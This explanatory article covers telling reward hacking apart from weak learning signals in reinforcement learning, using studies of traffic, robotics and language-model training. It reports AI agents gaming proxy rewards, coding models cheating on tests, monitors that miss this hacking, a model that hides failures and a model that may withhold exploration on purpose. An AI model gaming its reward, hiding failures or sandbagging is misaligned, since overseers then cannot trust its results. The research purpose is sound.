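The true reward also fell with little warning. Pan and colleagues found that larger networks did worse under five proxies, and under four of these the true reward dropped suddenly at some size, as the agents switched to a different strategy. The car that stopped on the ramp is one example. Another comes from a simulated epidemic, where the proxy counted health and economic costs but left out political ones. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions before there were many visible signs of infection. This kept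 both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it was politically costly. Extrapolating from the true reward of smaller agents would have missed these changes.

The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it rated a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. One detector scored 88.9 percent on a traffic task but 45.2 percent on the epidemic task, and every detector scored below 60 percent on at least one task.

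Pan and colleagues found only one negative correlation in their tests, in the on-ramp task, where the proxy was average speed. But Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation between average speed and short commutes in a very similar version of this task. They measured it on simulated human-like driving, whereas Pan and colleagues measured theirs on the agents they were training. The comparison isn't exact, because one study used single time steps and the other used whole episodes. Still, we would expect the sign to change if agents do things that human drivers hardly ever do.

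### Why training can break the correlation

An invented version of the ramp shows how this happens. Suppose that traffic is always in one of three situations:

| Situation | Share of time under human-like driving | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow traffic | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Fast traffic | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Car blocking the ramp | 0.1% | 2 | −10 |

Under human-like driving, the correlation between the two rewards is 0.78, so the proxy looks good. But an agent that maximises the proxy will always block the ramp, which raises the average proxy reward from 0.50 to 2 and lowers the average true reward from 0.49 to −10. If we pool equal amounts of human-like driving and the agent's driving, the correlation is −0.87. The reward function stayed the same, but training moved the agent from situations where the two rewards agree to one where they conflict.

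If human drivers never blocked the ramp, the first correlation would be exactly 1. Even a perfect correlation therefore applies only to situations in the data, and a learning algorithm that searches for high proxy reward may well find others.

This is why Laidlaw and colleagues tie their definition of reward hacking to a base policy. They also prove how far the agent can move away from that policy before the correlation stops being a guarantee. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the changes in average true and proxy reward compared with the base policy, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. If $r$ is the correlation under the base policy, then

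$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The $\chi^2$ term measures how differently the two policies spend their time:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a))^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)},$$

where $\mu(s,a)$ is the discounted share of time that a policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$. Dividing by $\mu_{\text{base}}$ makes the term very large if the agent often does something that the base policy rarely does. The bound does not apply if the agent does something that the base policy never does.

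Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the same definition but ask a slightly different question. Many different true rewards could have correlation $r$ with the proxy, so which of them would be worst for a given policy? They calculate the answer, which gives a tighter bound:

$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \geq r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}.$$

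We can apply both bounds to the ramp. One policy makes a small change, which produces fast traffic 60 percent of the time and slow traffic 40 percent of the time, and never blocks the ramp. The other policy always blocks it.

| | Small change | Always blocks the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Change in proxy reward | 0.20 | 2.99 |
| Lower bound from Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.09 | −21.8 |
| Lower bound from Liu and colleagues | 0.12 | −17.5 |
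| Actual change in true reward | 0.19 | −17.5 |

For the small change, both bounds are above zero, so the correlation is enough to guarantee an improvement. The same correlation allows a disaster for the policy that blocks the ramp. That policy's proxy gain is 15 times larger, so we would pick the wrong policy if we judged them by proxy reward.

### Using the correlation to limit training

Both bounds suggest a way to train: maximise the proxy reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on five tasks, all of which had a positive correlation under the base policy. Three were versions of Pan and colleagues' traffic, epidemic and blood glucose simulations. In the fourth, a small reward model served as the proxy for training a chatbot and a larger one as the true reward. The fifth was a grid where a robot waters tomatoes but also gets proxy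 reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds:

| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Proxy with $\chi^2$ penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −1,150 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −47,600 | −43,400 |
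| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the base policy on every task, even though the correlations were positive. Policies trained with the penalty did better than the base policy on every task. They achieved most of the possible improvement on traffic and blood glucose, but little of it on the epidemic. These results use whichever of several penalty strengths gave the highest true reward, so a designer who can't measure the true reward might do less well.

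The penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. Chatbot developers usually penalise differences between the actions of the trained policy and those of the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues show that this can fail in longer tasks. On the blood glucose task, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step looked similar to the base policy, but the small differences added up and took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising differences in the states the policies reach avoids this problem. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent.

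Liu and colleagues train the agent against the worst true reward that fits the correlation. They report that this consistently gave better worst-case returns than the earlier method across five environments, and that results varied less when they changed the assumed correlation. The better worst-case returns are unsurprising, since the method optimises for them. The method also needs a value for $r$, which a designer can't calculate without some measurements of the true reward.

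Another option is to look for where the correlation breaks and repair the reward there. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) train a policy on the proxy reward, then ask people whether they prefer its trajectories or those of a reference policy. When the preferences contradict the proxy, they learn a correction to it, mainly by lowering the reward for the behaviour that people disliked. They then train a new policy and repeat the process. On benchmarks that included some of Pan and colleagues' tasks, this matched or outperformed learning a reward from scratch, with far fewer comparisons.

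The choice of trajectories to compare matters for diagnosis. In the ramp example, comparing any human-like drive with the trained agent's driving would reveal the fault immediately, but comparing human-like drives with each other would almost never reveal it.

### High reward and no correlation, but no exploit

Reward can also be high but only weakly correlated with the outcome when the agent has not exploited anything. *Critical-State RL* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated field survey in which a language model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, picks a set of equipment before the program draws the terrain and keeps it for the rest of the episode. The choice is right if it suits most of the terrain that follows. The researchers collected 29,982 episodes from the model before training it on the task.

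| | Right equipment | Wrong equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the end | 0.930 | 0.951 |
| Average return over the whole episode | 3.26 | 1.90 |

The final reward was high for both the right and wrong choices, but 0.16 standard deviations higher for the wrong one. Since $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ can't exceed one half, the correlation between reward and the right choice must lie between −0.08 and 0. High reward with a weak negative correlation is supposed to suggest exploitation.

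The explanation here is that the final reward includes no direct penalty for bad equipment and is close to its maximum almost regardless of the choice. In episodes with seven or more turns in the field, the average reward was near 0.999 for both right and wrong equipment, and the two averages differed by about 0.0001. The model could not have learned to exploit this reward, because it had not yet trained on it. It also could not have picked the wrong equipment deliberately, because the terrain did not exist yet when it chose.

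The full return also includes rewards for individual scans, which depend on the equipment. It differs by 0.60 standard deviations in the right direction, for a correlation of at most 0.30. So whether the reward appears to track the choice of equipment depends on which part of the reward we use. The final reward is a poor signal for learning to choose equipment because of a gap in what it measures, so a designer would waste time looking for a cheating agent.

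Conversely, a reward can track success without giving the agent anything to learn from. Chen and colleagues also studied tasks where a tool the model needs only becomes available after one turn, so the model should wait and then use it. In one group of attempts, the model waited correctly every time, but some attempts earned 1 and others 0, depending on what it did after the tool appeared. The reward varied a lot, but none of that variation could teach the model whether to wait.

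To separate the two sources of variation, the researchers sampled eight responses at the same point in a task and continued each one four times. If the average reward differs between responses, the choice of response matters. If it differs only between continuations of the same response, the variation is noise as far as that choice is concerned. In symbols, for a situation $x$, a response $a$ and a reward $z$,

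$$\text{Var}(z \mid x) = \text{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid x, a]\big) + \mathbb{E}_a\big[\text{Var}(z \mid x, a)\big],$$

and only the first term on the right gives the model a reason to prefer one response to another.

That term was 0.0103 for the response before the tool appeared and 0.0267 for the response after it. Training on only the later response raised accuracy from 14 to 28.3 percent, averaged over four seeds. Training on only the earlier response lowered accuracy to 9.5 percent in a single run.

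## How well do simple diagnostic rules work on real training runs?

Interpreting a correlation takes time and some judgement about which episodes to include. A rule with fixed cut-offs is easier to automate, because a program only has to compare a run's average return and success rate with them. Wang and colleagues built such rules into a system that repairs faulty rewards, and ran enough tests to show where the rules go wrong.

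### Automatic warnings about a reward

Their system uses a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to design the reward:

1. Haiku reads a description of the task and writes a reward function, usually the game's own reward plus bonuses for intermediate steps. Adding bonuses like these to guide an agent towards a rare final reward is known as reward shaping.
2. PPO trains an agent on this reward for a short probe run, which lasts 500 episodes on grid tasks.
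3. A program applies the rules to the probe's average return and success rate. If the success rate is at least 95 percent, the reward goes straight to step 5.
4. Otherwise, Haiku gets its old code, the measurements and any warnings, and writes a new version. This can happen up to three times.
5. A new agent trains from scratch on the final reward, for 3,000 episodes on grid tasks.

Two rules could produce warnings on the grid tasks:

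| Average return in the probe | Success rate | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | Below 20% | Possible reward hacking |
| Below 0.1 | Below 10% | Shaping may be too weak |

A third rule, for stalled learning, applies only after 1,000 episodes, so a 500-episode probe could never trigger it. Wang and colleagues call the hacking rule a heuristic, "not proof of reward hacking".

They used 13 tasks. Nine came from MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that includes DoorKey. The other four came from MuJoCo, a physics simulator: two involved reaching for a target with a robot arm, and two involved making a simulated body run or hop. Most results are averages over ten random seeds. On an 8×8 version of DoorKey, the success rates at the end of training were:

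| Reward used in training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original sparse reward, 3,000 episodes | 2.3% |
| Original sparse reward, 4,500 episodes | 4.7% |
| One of Haiku's functions, paying 0.02 per forward step | about 5% |
| Haiku's first attempts, average | 58.3% |
| Haiku's refined rewards, average | 97.6% |
| Reward shaped by hand | 100% |

The second and third rows have almost the same success rate but opposite problems. The original reward is probably sound, since it trained agents to 99.8 percent success on a 5×5 grid. On the larger grid, the agent rarely earned that reward, and 50 percent more training barely helped. The reward of 0.02 per step forward, by contrast, was easy to earn, and 50 such steps earned as much as the fastest possible win under the original reward.

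The rules classify this pair correctly. Under the original reward, a failure earns 0 and a success at most 1, so the average return can't exceed the success rate. When the success rate is 4.7 percent, both are below 0.1, which triggers the warning about weak shaping. When each step forward earns 0.02, an agent can pass a return of 0.5 in 26 steps without solving anything, which triggers the hacking warning.

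Wang and colleagues also checked whether the variation between runs came from the rewards or from luck in training. When they trained ten agents on one of Haiku's reward functions, the success rates had a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, compared with 47.5 points when they used ten different functions and kept the training seed fixed. So for this task, a low success rate usually meant that the reward function was bad.

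Refinement helped on some tasks but not others. It raised the success rate from 11.7 to 86.7 percent on KeyCorridor, another grid task with several stages. On LavaGap, where the agent has to avoid lava, the refined rewards did worse than the original (54.4 against 64.4 percent). On the hardest tasks, the success rate stayed at or below 1 percent with every reward.

### What the cut-offs assume

Rules with fixed cut-offs can give different diagnoses when the reward is rescaled. Suppose a run has an average return of 0.06 and a success rate of 5 percent, which triggers the warning about weak shaping. If the designer multiplies every reward by ten, the same behaviour has an average return of 0.6 and triggers the hacking warning, even though the reward still ranks all policies in the same order.

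Real progress can also look like reward hacking. Under the denser DoorKey reward described earlier, an agent that always opens the door but reaches the goal in only 10 percent of episodes has an average return of about 0.7. The rule flags this agent, even though it has learned most of the task and may just need more training. We should expect such false alarms midway through any task with several rewarded stages. Wang and colleagues advise raising the cut-off or turning the rule off if the agent is making useful progress.

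The rule also misses hacking whenever the success rate is 20 percent or higher. In *CriticHack*, robots learning to open a drawer started with a success rate of 17.2 percent and handled the wrong object in 14.1 percent of attempts. Both rates rose in all five runs that used an AI reward model called Robometer. Training on the simulator's true reward raised success at least as much without increasing the wrong-object failures. A three-point rise in the success rate would have been enough to stop the rule from detecting the hacking, even as wrong-object failures became more common.

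### Did the warnings help?

To see which rules mattered, Wang and colleagues removed them one at a time and repeated the whole process with three seeds:

| Task | All rules | No hacking rule | No weak-shaping rule | No stalled-learning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 93% | 95% | 64% | 97% |
| KeyCorridor | 71% | 100% | 100% | 18% |
| UnlockPickup | 21% | 25% | 23% | 23% |

Success on KeyCorridor rose from 71 to 100 percent without the hacking rule. Wang and colleagues suggest that false alarms had been leading Haiku to spoil rewards that were working. That is plausible for a task with several stages, but with only three seeds, the 29-point rise could easily be luck. The last column shows a 53-point drop on the same task without the stalled-learning rule, but that rule had never fired, so removing it can't have caused the drop.

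Results on KeyCorridor were also noisy in other parts of the study, where six sets of runs with the default settings had average success rates of 87, 71, 55, 53, 40 and 35 percent. Wang and colleagues kept the hacking rule partly because they saw it as a modest safeguard on UnlockPickup, but success on that task was slightly higher without it.

They also varied the cut-offs, with up to five seeds for each setting:

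| Setting | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking warning above a return of 0.3 | 80% | 74% |
| Above 0.5 (default) | 94% | 53% |
| Above 1.0 | 99% | 48% |

Higher cut-offs were associated with better results on DoorKey and worse results on KeyCorridor. The best success cut-off also differed between the tasks, at 20 percent on DoorKey and 10 percent on KeyCorridor. But the standard errors on KeyCorridor are around 20 points, and even for the rule that never fired, the average varied between 53 and 100 percent across cut-offs. These results don't support a universal cut-off, and they are too noisy to show which cut-off suits each task.

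Longer probes may help more. With three seeds, extending the probe from 500 to 800 episodes raised success on KeyCorridor from 40 to 100 percent, but made no real difference on DoorKey. A longer probe gives an agent that has learned some of the steps more time to learn the last one.

The strongest evidence about the warnings comes from changing what Haiku was told after each probe. Its usual prompt listed the same common mistakes whatever had happened in the run, such as rewarding every step, confusing the numbers that stand for actions, and making bonuses too small.

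| What Haiku received besides its old code | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Measurements and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Measurements, the list and the warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The list accounts for most of the improvement on both tasks. The warnings added 10 and 16 points, but neither gain was statistically significant. On DoorKey, nearly all of the 10 points came from one of the ten seeds, which reached 100 percent with the warnings and 1 percent without them.

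The warnings can't have played any part in the refinement that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail. Haiku's first DoorKey reward included 0.01 for every step the agent spent holding the key, and the probe had a success rate of 29 percent, which is too high for either active rule to fire. Haiku removed the bonus anyway, and the success rate rose to 67 percent in the next probe, 78 percent in the one after and 99 percent in full training.

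When Haiku got the list and a full description of the task's interface before its first attempt, refinement had less to fix. In tests of this setup with three language models on two tasks, the effect of refinement ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 16, and none of the six differences was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A simpler search that gave Haiku no warnings and kept the best of several candidates did at least as well with the same number of training episodes.

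All of these experiments measure how well agents performed after the warnings. They don't compare each warning with an independent judgement of whether the agent was hacking its reward, so the rules' error rates are unknown.

### When nobody measures success

The clearest false alarms came from HalfCheetah and Hopper, where a simulated body learns to run or hop. These tasks have no definition of success, only a return that grows as the body moves further, so the software recorded every episode as unsuccessful. Because returns were around 2,000 and the success rate was 0, the hacking rule fired after every probe, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of its reward.

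On Hopper, agents trained this way reached an average return of 525, while agents trained on the ordinary reward for the same total number of episodes reached 882. Agents trained on the ordinary reward had reached only 453 after 1,000 episodes, so the problem was mostly too little training, and the reward did not need to be changed.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule for these tasks. The new rule warns if the average return falls by more than 10 percent or changes by less than 5 percent from the first half of a probe to the second. This ended the false hacking alarms but did not clearly improve the agents. A safer design would treat a missing success rate as missing and turn off any rule that needs it.

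### Forty robot tasks sorted by perceived and true success

Schroeder and colleagues avoided one weakness of these cut-offs by using the same scale for every task. Every reward model estimated the robot's progress, with 100 percent meaning the task was finished. For each of the 40 tasks, the researchers plotted the final policy's perceived success and true success. Perceived success was the highest progress estimate in an episode, averaged over episodes. True success was the highest true reward in an episode, averaged the same way.

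This plot is the basis for the finding that general-purpose models such as GPT-5 failed mainly through reward hacking, while SOLE-R1's failures more often came from a weak signal. An appendix describes the criteria but doesn't give a numeric boundary between high and low or the number of tasks in each group.

Using the highest estimate can also inflate perceived success when the model makes random errors. Suppose a model wrongly reports success in 5 percent of frames at random. In an episode of 20 frames, the chance of at least one such error is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64 percent. Perceived success would then be high even for a robot that moved at random and had not learned to fool the model. Measuring the robot's perceived success before training would reveal this problem.

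The researchers' review of 100 attempts by hand supports their sorting, because SOLE-R1's main errors differed from those of the other models:

| Main error of the reward model | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Could not tell the state of an object | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Relied on appearances, such as being near the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
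| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The general-purpose models often mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. The two Gemini models made these errors even though their prompt included an instruction to estimate conservatively if progress was unclear. When SOLE-R1 relied on appearances, it usually gave a moderate score, which left less for a robot to exploit.

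Schroeder and colleagues also found a low correlation between predicted and true reward in many of SOLE-R1's signal-limited failures. In these failures, the robot hovered near an object or kept tapping a handle while its scores stayed low. A rule that treated any weak correlation as a sign of hacking would have misclassified these runs.

The changes to SOLE-R1's training described earlier moved failures between these groups, while the boundaries between the groups stayed the same. The version without written reasoning had more signal-limited failures. Its scores barely changed after small but important events, such as the gripper's fingers closing, and stayed flat for long periods before jumping. Robots more often exploited the version trained without footage of real failures. That version was still trained on successful videos with parts played backwards, so it had examples of progress being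 undone but few of a robot getting close and failing.

A third version of the reward model had no general training on spatial relations or on changes between images. Robots trained with it succeeded less often overall and hacked their reward more often. It was more sensitive to camera angle and texture, and it could treat a partly hidden object as grasped. These changes suggest that the two groups reflect real differences between reward models.

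*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports a case that almost any diagnostic rule would catch. A robot was trained to assemble a nut using a vision-language model's judgement of whether the task was complete. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

Other runs may not fit into one group. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scoring robots too low and too high. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer, and 5 out of 5 to one still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was meant to go. The low score weakens the signal for a correct action, and the high score rewards a failure. A robot trained on this model's scores could have both problems, and fixing one would not fix the other.

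### Two language-model runs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the model, so every answer in every GRPO group was wrong. The rule for weak shaping would have fired, and the failure was indeed signal-limited. But Verma moved to an easier task and raised the difficulty gradually, and did not need larger bonuses.

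In his next example, every answer failed at first, but for a different reason. He was training a model on Countdown, the puzzle of combining numbers to reach a target, and had limited its answers to 256 tokens. All of them hit the limit before they were finished, so none could pass. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only about 3 percent of answers were cut off, and the reward reached 2.96 out of a maximum of about 3. A rule based on return and success can't distinguish the failures caused by the 256-token limit from those caused by a task that is too hard.

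Verma now checks three things when a new run has a flat reward, before he changes the algorithm:

1. Do the answers finish, or does the length limit cut them off?
2. Does the reward program find the answer in the model's output, or does it return zero because it expected another format?
3. Do the rewards differ within any of the groups?

A zero reward can also be a false alarm. Verma nearly stopped a healthy run in which a 32-billion-parameter model was learning hard competition maths. About 70 percent of the steps had zero reward, but the others averaged 0.48 and the model was improving steadily. The average over all steps was about 0.14, above Wang and colleagues' cut-off of 0.1. Someone checking single steps would usually have seen zero reward and could have concluded that the model wasn't learning.

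In the second failure, the reward looked healthy while the model got worse. Verma was training a model to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward combined the F1 score of its answer with a bonus for using words from the retrieved text, and penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. The model could improve its score on the extra terms whether or not its answer was right. These were its results:

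| Training step | Reward | Accuracy on separate test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | rising | 26.8% |
| 1,000 | about 0.50 | 19.9% |

At step 1,302, training collapsed and the model's answers became so long that the length limit cut them off. Verma first suspected the limit and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. The hacking stopped only when he scaled the extra reward terms in proportion to how correct the answer was. He now recommends first looking at each part of the reward separately and checking what the model is doing when a run's reward rises while its test accuracy falls.

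Wang and colleagues' hacking rule would have been little help here. At step 500, the accuracy was too high to trigger the rule. At step 1,000, the reward and the accuracy were almost exactly at the two cut-offs, so the result would have depended on rounding. Their movement in opposite directions was much more informative than either value.

But comparing trends requires a large enough test. Verma calculates that when accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points for a test of 36 questions and 4 points for one of 500. Some of his early tests of the search model had only about 36 questions per dataset, too few to reliably detect a 7-point fall. He also found that the reward could lag behind the model's real ability by 50 to 100 steps, so a short flat stretch in the reward is not a good reason to stop a run.

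### Other ways to raise an alarm

In coding tasks, one obvious rule is to flag a program that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for catching models that cheat on programming problems, found that this rule also flags honest solutions that fail on new cases. The rule misses some cheating too, because a model may try to cheat and still fail the visible tests. In the same benchmark, language models that read and judged the solutions were highly effective at detecting cheating.

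Detecting when hacking begins during training seems harder. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several detectors on six language-model training runs where the reward came from a list of criteria. Two monitors that followed a fixed procedure to check the model's written reasoning at each step missed the hacking in three of the six runs. Showing them the proxy reward did not make them more accurate on the others. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, often detected hacking but dated the start too early in some cases and too late in others.

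A program could also learn its cut-offs from data. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes a detector that calculates the typical ratio of proxy reward to true reward in normal episodes. It then scores how unusual each new episode is and raises an alarm if the score is above the 90th percentile of scores in its training data. This avoids using one cut-off for every task. But if all the training episodes were normal, about one in ten similar episodes would still trigger an alarm. The ratio is also undefined when the true reward is zero, so a designer can't set the baseline using episodes from an agent that has never succeeded at a success-or-nothing task.

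## Which tests help when no run has succeeded?

If an agent has never succeeded, its designer has no successful episodes to compare with the failures, but may be able to get one another way. A person can play the game, an engineer can script a robot's movements, and maths problems usually come with answers. The designer can then run the known solution through the reward function, without any training, to see what reward the agent would have received for succeeding.

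### Scoring a known solution

The Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2018) checks whether the reward or the learning algorithm is at fault. In one example, a program learns to land a helicopter with its engine off, but its landings are bumpier and look less safe than a human pilot's. The designer calculates the reward for both flights. If the human's flight earns a higher reward, the reward ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better one. If it earns the same or less, the reward is at fault. The human's flight only has to be better than the program's, not the best possible.

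DoorKey can illustrate each result. Suppose an episode allows 640 steps, and a hand-written route reaches the green square in 20 steps, 12 of them forward. The failing agent walks in circles for all 640 steps, half of them forward.

| Reward function | Return for the written route | Return for the failing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.97 | 0 |
| Original reward plus 0.02 per step forward | 1.21 | 6.40 |

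Under the original reward, the agent has missed a behavior that would earn more, so better exploration could help. That reward may still have other flaws. With the bonus for steps forward, this failure earns over five times as much as success, so the modified reward is misspecified.

These returns are undiscounted. With a discount factor of 0.99, the second row becomes about 1.02 for the route and 1.00 for walking in circles, because much of the circling agent's reward comes late in the episode. Both versions are worth calculating, because the undiscounted returns show whether the reward matches what the designer wants from a whole episode, and the discounted returns show what the algorithm is set up to maximise. If the two versions rank the two behaviours differently, the discount factor is part of the problem.

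The known solution should also use the same controls and observations as the agent. If a human pilot can see something that the program's sensors miss, the pilot's success may prove that the reward is obtainable, but not that this program could obtain it.

When returns vary between episodes, a small difference may be chance. Suppose 30 episodes of the known solution average 6.0 with a standard deviation of 3, and 30 of the agent's average 5.0 with a standard deviation of 4. The standard error of the difference is

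$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{30} + \frac{4^2}{30}} = 0.91,$$

so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.8 to 2.8, and the test is undecided. With 120 episodes each, the same averages would give an interval from 0.1 to 1.9. Starting both policies from the same 30 positions can be cheaper. If the differences between paired episodes have a standard deviation of 2, the interval is about 0.3 to 1.7.

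Averages can also hide a rare exploit, so the designer should look at the agent's highest-scoring failures. One failed episode that outscores the known solution is enough to show that the reward can rank a failure above a success, even if the agent's average is near zero.

A run may fail for different reasons on different tasks. Ng recommends repeating the comparison for each error and counting how many errors have each cause. If 95 percent of a speech recogniser's errors come from its scoring function, even a perfect search for the highest-scoring transcript would remove only about 5 percent of them. A designer training a language model could make the same count over the tasks the model fails.

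### Comparing two failures

The comparison needs only two episodes, one clearly better than the other, and neither has to be a complete solution. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used it on published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a drive that goes well until the car crashes halfway to its destination with an episode in which the car stays parked. They could calculate both returns for nine of the reward functions they studied in detail, and seven of those gave the crash a higher return.

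A wrongly ordered pair doesn't show how much the flaw matters, but Knox and colleagues suggest that the flaw is probably serious if people strongly prefer the episode that the reward ranks lower, as they would here.

The other two reward functions passed this test but failed a stricter one. Knox and colleagues calculated how likely a crash would have to be before each reward ranked driving no higher than staying parked. If $p$ is the probability of a safe drive, the break-even point is where

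$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{safe}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

With returns of 0 for parking, 10 for a safe drive and −50 for a crash, as in the earlier example, $p$ is 5/6, so driving has a higher expected return than parking as long as the chance of a crash is below one in six. None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive more safely than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one was for a racing video game.

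When an agent is already misbehaving, Knox and colleagues suggest editing one of its episodes as little as possible to remove the unwanted behaviour, then scoring both versions. If the original gets more reward, the reward function probably has a loophole.

### Making the task easier without changing the reward

When nobody has a solution, a designer can look for a version of the task that the agent sometimes solves. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) did this with a graph puzzle in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* Each graph has a central point with several branches. The model gets a list of the connections and must write out the path from the centre to the end of one branch. The reward is 1 for the correct path and 0 otherwise.

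With ten branches of ten points each, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct earned no reward under a variant of GRPO. Three methods designed to help with sparse rewards did no better. Two of them give a reasoning step credit if continuing from it leads to success more often than continuing from the point before it. None of the continuations succeeded, so every step got zero credit.

The researchers then made half of the training problems easier, using graphs with five branches of five points. The same GRPO variant with the same reward learned to solve the hard graphs. A model trained only on the easier graphs solved about 65 percent of the hard ones, so it could have supplied the known solutions for Ng's test.

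But not every easier problem helped. When the easy half had only two branches, the model often explored two branches and then stopped, which did not work on a graph with ten. When the branches had only two points, the model learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both cases, the average training reward levelled off near 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Measuring success separately for each difficulty would show this. Mixing all the types worked, and the training reward reached 1.

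If an agent still fails after such a change, this is only weak evidence that the reward is wrong, because the designer may have picked the wrong easy problems.

Starting episodes near the goal, as Go-Explore does when it trains its networks, can also show where the agent gets stuck. Suppose an agent in DoorKey picks up the key in 20 percent of episodes. Started from the situations it reaches that way, it opens the door 5 percent of the time, and started from the open door, it reaches the goal 10 percent of the time. Its overall success rate is then about

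$$0.20 \times 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.001.$$

A few hundred episodes at each stage would give a rough estimate of this number, whereas 300 ordinary episodes would contain no success about 74 percent of the time. The estimate is valid only if the later stages start from situations the agent actually reaches. If the agent fails even when started one step from the goal, a bug is more likely than a sparse reward.

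### What do repeated failures prove?

The remaining option is to sample many more attempts. If none succeeds, we can't conclude that success is impossible, but we can put a limit on how likely it is. With a success probability of $p$, the chance of $n$ independent failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

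The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996. The statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, applied the same kind of bound to a small coding model that never hid a failure in 36 runs. The true rate was probably below about 8 percent, so the model may still hide some failures.

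The bound also shows how much learning signal could remain:

| Failures without a success | Upper bound on success rate | Groups of 16 with a success, at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 99.7% |
| 36 | 8.0% | 74% |
| 256 | 1.2% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 4.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.5% |

Even after 256 failures, as many as one group in six might contain a success to learn from. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than one group in 100 would contain one takes about 4,800 failures.

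If the attempts have different chances of success, for example because they are spread over many problems, the bound applies to their average. Ten failures on each of 1,000 problems limit the average success rate to 0.03 percent, but the ten failures on any one problem only limit its rate to 26 percent. The model could still solve one problem a quarter of the time and none of the others. Near-identical answers also give less evidence than the formula assumes, so sampling with little randomness can make success look rarer than it would be with more varied attempts.

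An upper bound on the success rate should not be treated as an estimate of it. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using the bound in later decisions to be conservative can backfire, and they recommend including what is already known. After 256 failures, a designer who treated the bound of 1.2 percent as the success rate would expect a success about every 86 attempts. But suppose experience with similar tasks had suggested a rate of about 0.1 percent, with the uncertainty represented by a Beta(1, 999) distribution. The 256 failures would lower the expected rate only slightly, to $1/1{,}256$, or 0.08 percent. The bound would then be about 15 times too optimistic for deciding how many attempts to run.

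A model may also withhold exploration deliberately, and these measurements could mistake that for a sparse reward.

### When the verifier rejects correct work

A faulty verifier can give zero reward even when the agent succeeds. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens on a large collection of maths problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote four answers to each problem, and a widely used rule-based program compared them with the reference answers. Two language models then checked the answers that were in the right format but that the program had marked wrong, about 226,000 in all. The two models agreed that 38.5 percent of these were correct. The researchers reviewed 200 of the answers that both models had accepted and found that 199 were correct.

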